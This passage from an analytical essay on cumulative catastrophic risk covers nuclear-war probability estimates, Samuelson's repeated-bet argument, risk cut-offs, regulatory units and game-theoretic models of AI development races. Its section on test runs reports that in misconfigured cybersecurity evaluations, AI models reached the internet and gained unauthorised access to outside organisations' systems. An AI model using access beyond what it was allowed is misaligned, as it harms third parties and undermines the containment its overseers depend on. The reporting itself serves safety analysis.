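Keeping nuclear weapons ready to launch is a state hazard, because every further year brings new chances for a crisis or a false alarm to end in war. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so we can't calculate a rate from past cases. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, compares each year from 1955 to a coin toss, with heads for war and tails for peace, and the coin had come up tails 66 times in a row. By itself, that record is weak evidence that the risk is low. The chance of 66 peaceful years is 94 percent if the risk is 0.1 percent a year, 52 percent if it is 1 percent, and still 13 percent if it is 3 percent.

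Hellman, a Stanford engineer, therefore also looks at years in which catastrophe nearly happened. His model is the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had a perfect safety record until July 2000, when a tyre burst and ruptured a fuel tank. The leaking fuel caught fire and the aircraft crashed. Concorde tyres had already been failing ten to a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the Concorde failures had pierced a tank. Engineers could have estimated the chances of the remaining two steps, fire and crash, from accidents involving other aircraft.

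Hellman estimates the yearly risk of nuclear war only to the nearest power of ten. He thinks 10 percent is too high, because the world would have been very lucky to survive 66 years at that risk. He thinks 0.1 percent is too low, because it would mean present policies could continue for about 1,000 years before war became a serious possibility. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was the one major crisis in those 66 years. At that rate, 1,000 years would bring about 15 such crises, and Hellman thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war. That leaves about 1 percent a year, by which he means between a third of a percent and 3 percent. Over an 85-year life, a child's cumulative risk would be 25 percent at a third of a percent a year, 57 percent at 1 percent and 92 percent at 3 percent.

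The lower limit depends heavily on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was, and the people who managed it disagreed about that. President Kennedy put the chance of war between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the chance of a nuclear exchange at 1 in 100. If Bundy was right, 15 such crises would have an 86 percent chance of all ending peacefully, and one crisis every 66 years would add a risk of only about 0.015 percent a year. If the chance of war was one in three, the chance of all 15 ending peacefully would be only about 0.2 percent.

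Bundy's figure is probably too low. During the crisis, American leaders did not know that the Soviet submarines their destroyers were attacking carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet forces in Cuba had nuclear weapons to repel an invasion. According to one crew member, a submarine captain ordered his torpedo armed before another officer persuaded him not to fire it. Hellman suggests a chance of around 25 percent that this confrontation could have led to the torpedo's use, reasoning that one of the two officers wanted to use it. This is a guess from a sample of two, but a figure as low as 1 percent for the whole crisis is hard to defend. The frequency of such crises is also very uncertain. One crisis in 66 years is statistically compatible, at the 95 percent level, with a rate anywhere from one every 12 years to one every 2,600.

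Hellman's model keeps the risk constant, although he thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably contained more than 10 percent of the risk of all 66 years. That would make it at least 80 times as dangerous as an average month. Assuming a constant risk has little effect on a long-term estimate, because cumulative risk depends only on the total hazard, but it makes the model nearly useless for estimating the risk in a particular year. Hellman's 2008 estimate was lower. Vice reported it as a 10 percent chance that a child would die from a nuclear weapon. Hellman says he used conservative numbers then to avoid appearing alarmist.

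His estimate covers every route to a major nuclear war. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, consider only the case where the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. They call this "inadvertent" war and use "accidental" only for launches that no leader ordered.

Barrett and colleagues used a fault tree, a diagram that works back from a disaster through the combinations of events that could cause it. In the main branch, a false alarm causes a war only if officers treat it as serious enough to call the president and the president decides to launch. They assumed that false alarms arrive independently at a constant average rate, and multiplied that rate by the probability of each later failure. They took the number of alarms from American records for 1977 to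 1983, which show between 43 and 255 low-level alarms a year. They assumed that the yearly chance of a crisis was between 0 and 6 percent, most likely 2 percent. A computer then drew 10,000 combinations of plausible values and calculated the yearly risk for each.

| Assumption | Mean | Median | Middle 90% of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch at any time | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
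| Leaders would launch only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

These ranges are very wide, and the means are well above the medians because a minority of the results are very high. Much of the uncertainty is about what leaders would do in a situation that few of them have faced. For an event that had never happened, Barrett and colleagues estimated the probability from the number of times it could have. By their method, after ten serious alarms without a launch, the average probability of a launch at the next alarm would still be 1 in 12. They say that some of their probabilities are probably too high, but that the total may still be too low because the model leaves out many possible failures. They advise readers to give the exact values less weight than the ranges and trends.

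Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement*, also acknowledge that public information on how often even the American alarms occurred is limited. Their rough agreement with Hellman does not confirm his figure, because they took their assumptions about how often crises occur from his earlier work. Baum, De Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A model for the probability of nuclear war*, later set out scenarios for nuclear war more generally but did not estimate their total probability.

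Uncertainty about a constant yearly rate makes the cumulative risk lower than the average rate suggests. The true rate is unknown but the same in all 50 years, much like the rocket's flaw. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 3.9 percent, which averages 2 percent. The risk over 50 years is then 5 percent in one case and 86 percent in the other. The overall risk is therefore about 46 percent, which is still close to even but lower than the 64 percent the formula gives for a known rate of 2 percent.

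Even a modest reduction in yearly risk is valuable over a long period. Barrett and colleagues estimate that if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to identify a false alarm, and the median risk would fall from 0.9 percent to 0.3 percent a year. Over 50 years, that would reduce the cumulative risk from 36 percent to 14 percent.

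The former defence secretary James Schlesinger expected reliance on nuclear deterrence to last "more or less in perpetuity". At a constant risk of even 0.1 percent a year, the chance of a war within 1,000 years is 63 percent. Relying on deterrence forever could be reasonably safe only if the yearly risk kept falling fast enough that the sum over all years stayed small.

### Seven test runs out of millions

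AI developers test their models in very large numbers of separate runs, so accidents can happen even when the chance of one in any single run is tiny. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs to find cybersecurity tests in which a model had reached the internet by mistake. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of those runs, which made up three incidents, a model had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations.

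That search had missed some of the relevant records, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts automatically and had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found no other cases as serious as the first four. The total is therefore four incidents in seven runs, none of them a catastrophe.

The count does not include every incident in AI testing that year. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in August, but *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that testers had deliberately given an Anthropic model internet access, so it does not belong in a count of mistaken connections. OpenAI has also disclosed that a misconfigured test environment let its models reach the public internet.

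Dividing the number of accidents by the number of runs gives a poor estimate of the per-step risk. Six in 141,006 is nearly 3,000 times as high as seven in 481 million, mostly because the wider search included a great many records that had nothing to do with cybersecurity tests. The runs were also not independent. All seven accidents happened in tests from the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open, and four of them were repeats of one test that reached the same target. Anthropic believes that none would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. The risk per run was therefore probably much higher than either fraction in the misconfigured tests, and much lower in properly isolated ones.

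## Should each step be judged alone or as part of the whole course?

Under simple conditions, repeating a step doesn't change whether it is worth taking. If one step is worth its risk, so are a thousand, even though a thousand steps at a risk of 1 in 10,000 each carry a cumulative risk of 9.5 percent. Repeating a bad bet also doesn't make it a good one, though some people hope it will.

### Repetition multiplies the value of a step

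Suppose every step has the same gain b, stake L and risk p, and a catastrophe does not take away the gains from earlier steps. A single step is then worth (1 − p) × b − p × L. The competitor takes the second step only if she survives the first, which has a chance of 1 − p, and the third only if she survives both, which has a chance of (1 − p)². The expected number of steps she takes is therefore

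1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)^(n − 1) = [1 − (1 − p)^n] / p.

Multiplying this by the value of one step gives the value of a course of n steps:

[(1 − p) × b − p × L] × [1 − (1 − p)^n] / p.

The second factor is always positive, so the course is worth more than zero exactly when a single step is. With p at 1 in 10,000 and 1,000 steps, the second factor is about 952. For a gain of 1 per step, the two stakes from the earlier example give these results:

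| Stake | Value of one step | Value of 1,000 steps | 1,000 steps with p rounded to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | −1.0001 | −952 | +1,000 |
| 5,000 | +0.4999 | +476 | +1,000 |

In the lower row, a competitor accepts a 9.5 percent chance of losing 5,000, an expected loss of 476. The right comparison is with the expected gains from the whole course, about 952, rather than the gain of 1 from a single step. In the upper row, rounding p to zero overstates the value of the whole course by 1,952 units.

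The formula counts a step only if the competitor survives to take it, so it already accounts for the later gains that a catastrophe would prevent. L should leave out those gains, or they will be counted twice.

### Samuelson's hundred coin tosses

The economist Paul Samuelson proved a similar result in 1963, after a lunch conversation. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, he recalls offering some colleagues a bet in which they would win $200 if they called a coin toss correctly and lose $100 if they did not. One refused because "I would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but said he would accept a hundred such bets.

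The colleague would come out ahead if he called at least 34 of the 100 tosses correctly, and the chance of that is over 99 percent. But he could also lose as much as $10,000, and Samuelson objected that someone who maximises expected utility has to weigh how bad each loss would be as well as how likely he is to lose. Suppose the colleague would refuse a single bet however rich or poor the earlier ones had left him. He would then refuse the hundredth toss if he could, so he should prefer 99 tosses to 100. By the same reasoning he should prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

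Samuelson warned in a footnote against applying the theorem when this condition doesn't hold. A man who refuses the bet today might accept it if he were richer, in which case a long series may be worthwhile. The colleague's explanation shows how this can happen. Suppose each dollar he is down at the end of the day matters 2.5 times as much to him as each dollar he is up. One bet is then worth 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 250, or −25. Two bets leave him $400 up a quarter of the time, $100 up half the time and $200 down a quarter of the time, which is worth 100 + 50 − 125, or +25. So he can consistently refuse one bet and accept two, as long as he cares only about the final total.

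Economists have argued about how common such cases are. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, reports that Tversky and Bar-Hillel found examples in which the value of money changes suddenly at one level of wealth, as it does for the colleague in this version. Nielsen, Hellwig and Ross found more general conditions under which a person who refuses one favourable bet will accept a large enough number of them. But Whelan shows that these conditions fail under a standard economic assumption that people become more willing to take a given bet as they get richer. In one of his calculations, a person needs at least $401 to accept Samuelson's bet once and at least $1,103 to accept it eleven times. The second figure is only $3 more than the most that eleven bets could lose, so avoiding ruin is what matters here.

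Business students share the colleague's intuition. *Investment decisions and time horizon* describes an experiment in which they priced simple gambles to be played once, 5 times or 50 times. They showed signs of Samuelson's fallacy and systematically misjudged how the repeated gambles would turn out. Their judgements of risk depended on how likely they thought a loss was, and little on how widely they expected the results to vary.

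The hundred tosses were attractive partly because someone who lost the first still had 99 left to win the money back. A dangerous race offers no such chance to recover from a catastrophe. Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $1 against $2, because making each risk smaller helps a cautious person, while adding more risks of the same size may not. An insurer can make each risk smaller by sharing its losses among more owners, but this doesn't work for a catastrophe that ruins everyone.

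### When the whole course gives a different answer

The rule that repetition never changes the sign holds only if competitors keep their past gains when a catastrophe happens. Suppose instead that a catastrophe destroys those gains too. A company starts with 500 units, gains 1 with each safe step, and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing everything at each step. The first step is worthwhile because its expected gain is about 1 and its expected loss is 0.5. But the company has more to lose after every success. Once it has 999 units, the expected loss on the next step equals the expected gain, so it should stop after about 500 steps.

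| Steps planned | Chance of surviving them all | Holdings if it survives | Expected holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 500 | 500 |
| 499 | 61% | 999 | 606 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1,500 | 552 |
| 1,500 | 22% | 2,000 | 446 |

A company that kept comparing each new step with its original 500 units would never stop, and after about 1,255 steps its expected holdings would be lower than if it had never started. Whether this applies to a real race depends on how much of the gains can still be lost. A fortune saved for the future can be lost, unlike the years of good health that a new drug has already provided.

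Many races offer one prize at the end instead of a gain at every step. Suppose a project takes 1,000 steps, each with a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, and only a competitor who completes them all wins the prize B. The chance of success is 90.5 percent and the chance of catastrophe is 9.5 percent, so starting is worthwhile only if 0.905 × B is greater than 0.095 × L, where L is the stake. B must therefore be more than about 10.5 percent of the stake. A competitor who compared the whole prize with the risk of the next step would require a prize of only 0.01 percent of the stake. With a stake of 20,000, he would accept a prize of 2 when he needs one of about 2,100.

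The prize needed to justify continuing falls as the end approaches. If B is 1,500, starting has an expected value of about −546, so the competitor should stay out. If he starts anyway and gets through the first 277 steps safely, the remaining risk is low enough that he should carry on, and the last step is worth almost the full 1,500. So it may be right to finish a project that it was wrong to begin. Someone who hears that the next step is well worth taking should therefore ask whether this was also true at the start, especially if a similar project is about to begin.

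Repetition can also turn a bad step into a good one when the steps share a hidden danger. The rocket, for example, has a 1-in-100 chance of a design flaw that would make it explode on 1 launch in 100. With a gain of 1 and a stake of 20,000, the first launch is worth about −1. But after 70 safe launches, the flaw is unlikely enough that each further launch is worthwhile alone, and a programme of 1,000 launches has an expected value of about +791. The first 70 launches provide evidence about whether the flaw exists, but ground tests that could reveal it without putting 20,000 units at stake would be a better way to get that evidence.

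A decision-maker may also set a ceiling on the cumulative risk. A ceiling of 1 percent allows 100 steps at 1 in 10,000 each and forbids the next one, even if it is as valuable as the others. The decision-maker has to count risk from the beginning of the course, because a competitor who restarted the count after every 100 safe steps would never have to stop, though each new set of 100 carries another risk of about 1 percent. Ceilings are hard to justify by expected value alone, since the past risk is over and the next step is no worse than the last. They make more sense as a promise to the people exposed to the danger, who may have agreed to a total risk of no more than 1 percent.

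Aversion to ruin has a similar effect only if the dislike of a risk grows faster than its probability. If ruin is simply very bad, L should be larger, but a course still has the same sign as a single step. Suppose instead that a firm requires gains of at least three times the expected loss when the chance of ruin is above 5 percent, and otherwise only requires gains larger than the expected loss. With a stake of 5,000 and a gain of 1, each step brings about twice its expected loss, so the firm would approve any single step but reject a plan for 1,000 of them. The rule it applies therefore depends on whether managers ask for approval of one step or the whole plan.

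### Cutting a step into smaller ones

Rules that ignore small probabilities have this problem in a severe form. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, the Effective Altruism Forum essay that questioned the seatbelt example, describes a driver who ignores risks below some cut-off. A 500-mile drive carries about a one-in-a-million chance of death, which is above his cut-off, so he should wear a seatbelt. But if he decides again at the start of every mile, the risk each time is several hundred times smaller and falls below the cut-off, so he could drive the whole 500 miles without a belt. The essay points out that moving the cut-off does not help, because the journey can always be divided into shorter stretches.

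This resembles the partition problem, but here someone divides the action instead of the danger. That is easy to do in a race, even in good faith. Suppose a laboratory ignores risks below 1 in 10,000 and plans a training run with a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. For ordinary engineering reasons, it splits the run into 20 stages and reviews each one separately. Each stage has a risk of about 1 in 20,000, so the reviewers ignore that risk and approve every stage. The laboratory then takes the full 1-in-1,000 risk without anyone having considered it.

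Expected value does not have this weakness, as long as the reviewer divides the gain as well as the risk. Suppose a step has a gain of 1 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 20,000, so its expected loss is 2. If it is split into ten equal steps, each has a gain of 0.1 and an expected loss of 0.2, so the expected loss is still twice the gain. A reviewer would go wrong only by crediting the full gain to each smaller step.

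### Whose policy, and for how long?

Defenders of cut-offs can respond by applying them to a whole policy, such as always wearing a seatbelt. Monton agrees that people should evaluate repeated decisions together, though he does not explain how.

Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, sets a floor so that the chance of an outcome worse than the floor is at most half the cut-off, and sets a ceiling in the same way for the best outcomes. Any outcome beyond these limits is trimmed, which means it counts as though it were exactly at the limit. Suppose the cut-off is 1 in 1,000 for the step with a gain of 1 and a stake of 20,000. The 1-in-10,000 catastrophe is rarer than 1 in 2,000, half the cut-off, so a single step counts as a sure gain of 1. For a policy of taking 1,000 steps, the method trims only catastrophes in the first five steps, and only reduces losses of up to 20,000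 to 19,995. The policy is still worth about −952. Pruss says that small chances will not all be trimmed away if they come up often enough.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests keeping a running total. A person may ignore small changes in probability until together they exceed the cut-off, and must then count all of them. Under this rule, the laboratory would have to count the combined risk of its 20 stages, provided somebody keeps the total. A new manager who starts from zero could approve another series of stages whose risks are each too small to count.

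Both methods still need someone to say which decisions belong to the same policy. Suppose a rocket company makes five launches a year, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe, and ignores any risk below 1 in 1,000. The risk over one year is about 1 in 2,000, which the company ignores, but the risk over ten years is about 1 in 200, which it counts. Ten such companies together also have a risk of about 1 in 200 in a single year. The launches are equally dangerous however they are grouped, and the idea of a cut-off doesn't determine which grouping the company should use.

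Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, considers the widest version, in which people should ask whether everyone working on a problem together has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. This gives the right answer about the many asteroid defences that would each almost certainly fail. But it is hard to explain why a person who ignores tiny probabilities should care about a combined probability that she does not control. A commenter on *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepted that individuals should choose policies for their own conduct, since a driver who talks himself out of wearing a seatbelt today can use the same argument tomorrow. The commenter doubted that this extends to other people, because a person's decision influences their decisions far less than it influences that person's own later decisions.

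That objection is serious for a donor or voter deciding whether to help. It is weaker for a company in a race, which usually controls a long series of its own steps and often knows roughly how many it plans to take. For such a company, judging the whole programme is clearly better than judging each launch. But the cumulative risk of a programme long enough to matter will often exceed any plausible cut-off, in which case the cut-off makes little difference.

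### Units that regulators use

Safety regulators avoid some of this confusion by fixing the unit in advance. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for severe core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). An operator therefore cannot make the risk look smaller by reporting it per day or per component. For airliners, American and European guidance says that any failure that would be catastrophic should have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour.

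Regulators derived the aviation figure by dividing up a total. Experience suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with around a tenth of them due to faults in the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they limited the combined risk from all such faults to 1 in 10 million per flight hour. They assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the total among them. A manufacturer can therefore examine each failure separately while still accounting for the combined risk, although 100 was only a convenient assumption.

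Choosing a unit for measuring risk doesn't settle how many units to count. If 400 reactors each had a core-damage risk of exactly 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of at least one such accident would be about 4 percent each year and 63 percent within 25 years. Someone approving one reactor considers the 1 in 10,000 risk, but a government planning a national fleet should look at the 4 and 63 percent figures.

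Limits per unit of time also work better for state hazards than for step hazards. Suppose an advance has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, however long it takes. A company could meet a limit of 1 in 10,000 per month by spreading the advance over 100 months, without making it safer. It could meet a limit per step by taking smaller steps. A regulator worried about both tactics would also need a limit on the risk of the whole course.

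### One car journey or forty thousand

People's attitudes to a risk can change a great deal when someone describes it over a longer period. In 1978, when few American drivers wore seatbelts, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein estimated in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* that about 1 car journey in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. An average American made about 800 journeys a year, or 40,000 over 50 years, so the chance of a fatal accident over that period was about 1 percent and the chance of at least one disabling injury about 33 percent.

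They recruited 79 people, mostly students, through a university newspaper and showed each person one of the two sets of figures. Among those who saw the risks of a single journey, 10 percent thought the information would change how often they wore a seatbelt. Among those who saw the lifetime risks, 39 percent expected to wear one more often. Support for a law requiring seatbelts or airbags was 54 percent in the first group and 78 percent in the second. When the participants later saw both versions, 80 percent found the lifetime argument more convincing.

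The experiment paired the single-journey figures with a statement that seatbelts were unnecessary, and the lifetime figures with a statement that seatbelts were important, so the statements may have caused part of the difference. The participants also reported only what they expected to do. In a larger study, *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials for Increasing Use* (1982), Schwalm and Slovic assigned 285 people to eight groups, some of which saw or heard advertisements based on the lifetime risk of injury. A month later, 31 percent of the group with the heaviest exposure said they wore seatbelts more often, compared with 6 percent of those who had received no message. Observed seatbelt use rose sharply during the study, but the researchers could not attribute the rise to any particular message.

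Judging a risk over a lifetime instead of a single journey should make no difference, because repetition multiplies the risk and the effort of reducing it by the same factor. Suppose a seatbelt halves a 1-in-3.5-million chance of death on each journey. Wearing it once is worthwhile if the effort is less bad than a 1-in-7-million chance of dying, and the same comparison holds over 40,000 journeys. Someone who is persuaded by the lifetime figure but not by the single-journey figure must be misjudging at least one of them. Most people probably find it easier to weigh a 1-in-100 chance against a lifetime of small efforts than a 1-in-3.5-million chance against a single one.

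Slovic and colleagues had some sympathy for the drivers, because people can worry about only so many things and every safe journey without a seatbelt rewards them for leaving it off. People also neglect unlikely disasters when they buy insurance. In an earlier experiment, participants managed an imaginary farm and could insure it against five hazards, each with an expected loss of $495 and a premium of $500. While 73 percent insured against a 25 percent chance of losing $1,980, which they could easily have survived, only 33 percent insured against a 0.2 percent chance of losing $247,500, enough to lose the farm.

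### What safe experience teaches

People who learn about a risk through their own experience often treat it differently from people who read about it. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues tested this in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004) with 100 students in Israel, who each made three of six possible choices. Half read a description of the options. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid before making a choice for real money.

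In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The gamble's expected loss was slightly larger, at 3.2 points. Among students who read the description, 36 percent took the gamble, compared with 72 percent of those who learned by pressing the buttons. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight.

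Much of the explanation is that the students saw too few outcomes. They typically pressed the buttons 15 times in total before deciding, and 78 percent of them saw the rare event less often than its true probability would suggest. Fox and Hadar objected in 2006 that this sampling error could account for the result. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events even more than sampling error explains. This dispute matters less to someone judging a dangerous race than to psychologists, because a competitor who has never seen a catastrophe in 50 steps also has too small a sample and will be overconfident on either explanation.

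Later research has confirmed the difference but found it to be smaller. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, report a combined analysis of many such experiments. The average gap was 18.7 percentage points for choices between a risky and a safe option, 7 points when both options were risky, and 13.3 points for events with a probability of 5 percent or less. These events are still hundreds of times more common than a 1-in-10,000 catastrophe, so the size of the effect in a real race is uncertain.

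People who read the probabilities in these experiments tended to err in the other direction, choosing as though rare events were more likely than they were. Hertwig and colleagues suggest this may be why doctors and parents sometimes disagree about vaccines. A parent reads that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a certain vaccination, while a doctor remembers many children who were fine. An engineer who has seen years of safe launches and a critic who has read the accident estimates may disagree in the same way, even if both accept the same figure for the risk.

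## Why do rivals in a race accept risks they would refuse alone?

Suppose four companies can each take a step that gains the company 1 unit but has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, in which the four would lose 20,000 units, shared equally. The step can be worth taking for each company, because its own share of the loss is 5,000 units, which makes its expected loss only 0.5. But if all four take the step, each gains 1 and faces an expected loss of about 2 from the four steps combined. On average, each ends up about 1 unit worse off than if nobody had moved. A single owner of all four would have refused every step, since each would gain the owner 1 unit and add an expected loss of 2.

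Two forces push rivals into risks they would refuse alone. Part of the loss falls on others, which economists call an externality, and there is a prize for being ahead. If 0.8 of each company's gain of 1 comes from customers won from the other three, those gains cancel out when all four take the step, and each company is left with a gain of 0.2 and an expected loss of 2.

### Undercutting a rival's safety

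*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team makes a single decision, choosing a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. Each team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

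If two equally capable teams have an enmity of 1 and both have a safety level of 0.9, each wins half the time and has an expected value of 0.45. If one team lowers its safety to 0.89, it wins for certain and its expected value rises to 0.89. The other team can then drop to 0.88, and so on. In theory, they stop only when no safety is left and disaster is certain.

A lead in capability reduces this pressure. If the leader is ahead by d and chooses safety s, the rival can win only by lowering its own safety below s − d, so winning is worth at most s − d. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e), where e is the enmity between them. The rival therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as s is at most d/e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, that limit is 0.4, which still means a 60 percent chance of disaster. If the enmity fell to 0.2, the limit would rise to 1, which is full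 safety.

Armstrong and his co-authors conclude that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger. They also find, to their surprise, that the danger increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities. In a race with only one decision, a team cannot use this knowledge to respond to a rival's restraint.

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) divide the race into W rounds. In each round a developer plays either SAFE, which carries an extra cost, or UNSAFE, which makes progress s times as fast. The first to finish wins a large prize, and rivals who finish together share it. A developer who always plays UNSAFE has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains, and one who does so in half the rounds has half that risk. Developers tend to copy strategies that have been earning more.

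When the race is short, the prize matters far more than the gains from single rounds. If everyone is unsafe, developers win prizes s times as fast as they would if everyone were safe, but keep them only with probability 1 − p. Universal safety is therefore better for them when s × (1 − p) < 1, that is, when p > 1 − 1/s.

If half of the possible rivals are safe and half are unsafe, an unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, an average of three quarters. A safe developer wins half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, an average of one quarter. The unsafe average is three times the safe one, so unsafe behaviour spreads as long as 3 × s × (1 − p) is greater than 1, or p is below 1 − 1/(3s).

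If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, these limits are 33 percent and 78 percent. Between them, developers would all be better off safe, but copying the most successful leads them to be unsafe. Above 78 percent, the danger is high enough that safe behaviour spreads without regulation. Below 33 percent, developers in the model are all better off unsafe. Han and colleagues also let developers start safe and then copy their rival's last move, but this did not change the limits in a short race. In a very long race, the gains from each round matter more than the final prize, and safe strategies do much better.

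The conclusion about risks below 33 percent depends on which losses the model includes. In the model, a setback destroys the developer's own gains, and the results stay the same if the racers share that setback. If a catastrophe also ruined people outside the race, universal safety could be the better outcome even when the probability of catastrophe is far lower.

### Why a low risk can keep a race going

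In both of these models, a racer may accept a very large risk. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each respond to the other's speed, with the danger beginning once the leader passes a rising safety threshold. Their model shows why a small risk can be worse in the long run than a large one.

A firm's profit grows at rate α when the firm develops at full speed, and shrinks at rate β when its rival does. The safety threshold rises at a fraction g of full speed. Let α be 40 percent a year, β 30 percent a year and g one half. Suppose for simplicity that the hazard rate above the threshold is a constant λ.

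Both firms start level, exactly at the threshold. If both pace, they develop at half speed and run no risk, and their profits grow at 5 percent a year, which is half of 40 − 30 percent. If both race, their profits grow at 10 percent a year until disaster strikes. Racing together therefore adds 5 percentage points of growth and a hazard of λ, so it is better for both firms when λ is below 5 percent a year, or in general below (1 − g) × (α − β).

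A firm slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens can keep to the threshold and avoid the danger until the rival catches up. But doing so halves the leader's own growth, a loss of 20 percentage points a year, while the rival's progress hurts it as much as before. Slowing down while the rival races is worthwhile only when λ is above 20 percent a year, or in general above (1 − g) × α.

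These two limits separate three regions. An equilibrium here is a pair of strategies from which neither firm can gain by departing alone.

| Hazard above the threshold | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Racing forever, but not pacing forever |
| 5% to 20% a year | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 20% a year | Pacing, but not always racing |

In the middle region, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. At a hazard of 10 percent a year and a discount rate of 15 percent, racing is worth 6.7 times a firm's current yearly profit and pacing is worth 10 times. Both firms would prefer to pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. They can keep pacing if each knows that breaking away would start a permanent race.

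At a hazard of 4 percent a year, neither firm would want even a binding agreement to pace, because racing is now worth 11.1 times current profit, while pacing is still worth 10. Yet if the hazard stays constant, disaster is certain in the long run. The chance of disaster is 33 percent within 10 years, 63 percent within 25 and 98 percent within 100. The firms race anyway because they value the larger profits before the disaster more than the distant profits it would destroy.

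In this model, a risk is "low" if it is small compared with the extra growth in profits, and it can still be far too high for the public. Long-run ruin also depends on the hazard never falling away. It doesn't fall while both firms race, because capability pulls further ahead of the threshold every year. If safety research eventually caught up, the total hazard could stay finite.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If the threshold rises at 80 percent of full speed instead of 50, the two limits fall to 2 and 8 percent a year, because pacing means giving up less growth. A hazard of 4 percent then falls between them, where an agreement could work. But the agreement may not work if capability is already far above the threshold. The leader may then prefer to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would be slow and dangerous.

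### What rivals can see, and whom they trust

An agreement between rivals to pace themselves depends on noticing when one of them breaks it. AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a rival may learn of a breakthrough only months later. Fudenberg and Koh model such a delay, during which a firm can build a lead that its rival cannot undo.

With the growth and discount rates above and a hazard of 10 percent a year, their formula implies that cheating is not worthwhile if it would be detected within about 40 months. At a hazard of 6 percent, the limit is only about 8 months. A less dangerous race therefore needs quicker detection, because the fear of a permanent race is a weaker deterrent. Outside evaluators who work inside the companies could speed up detection.

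An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), examines both transparency and trust. In its model, the danger comes from advancing the technology rather than from having it, and a firm that stops can't start again. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both will have stopped by the time the hazard rate matches the growth in profit from a firm's own further progress. Each can safely stop at that point because it knows its rival will see this and stop too.

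If firms take too long to learn that a rival has stopped, there are also equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. But when the danger is great, this can require a long delay. In one example, a firm's own progress raises its profit by 50 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers it by 25 percent a year, and the race would cause a disaster after one year on average. Racing forever is then an equilibrium only if firms take more than 15 years on average to learn that a rival has stopped.

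That calculation assumes both firms are known to be rational. The paper also considers firms that fear their rival may be a fanatic who will never stop. When firms have little trust that their rival is rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms will very probably stop. At levels in between, either outcome is possible.

Better monitoring can backfire at moderate levels of trust. In the same example, suppose a firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. If news that a rival has stopped takes more than 2.3 years to arrive on average, both firms can agree to stop on the same date, because racing on until the other's stop is confirmed would be too dangerous. If the news arrives faster, the firms are tempted to wait for confirmation, and the agreement collapses. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the average delay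 is below about seven months, because a rational rival would then follow soon enough. A half-finished monitoring system could therefore be worse than none, at least where the firms would otherwise have trusted each other just enough to stop.

### How much of the risk comes from the prize?

Gan tries to measure the two forces separately in the model of AI development where going at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Each of three labs chooses how much of its computing power to put into capability research. A lab that arrives earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have.

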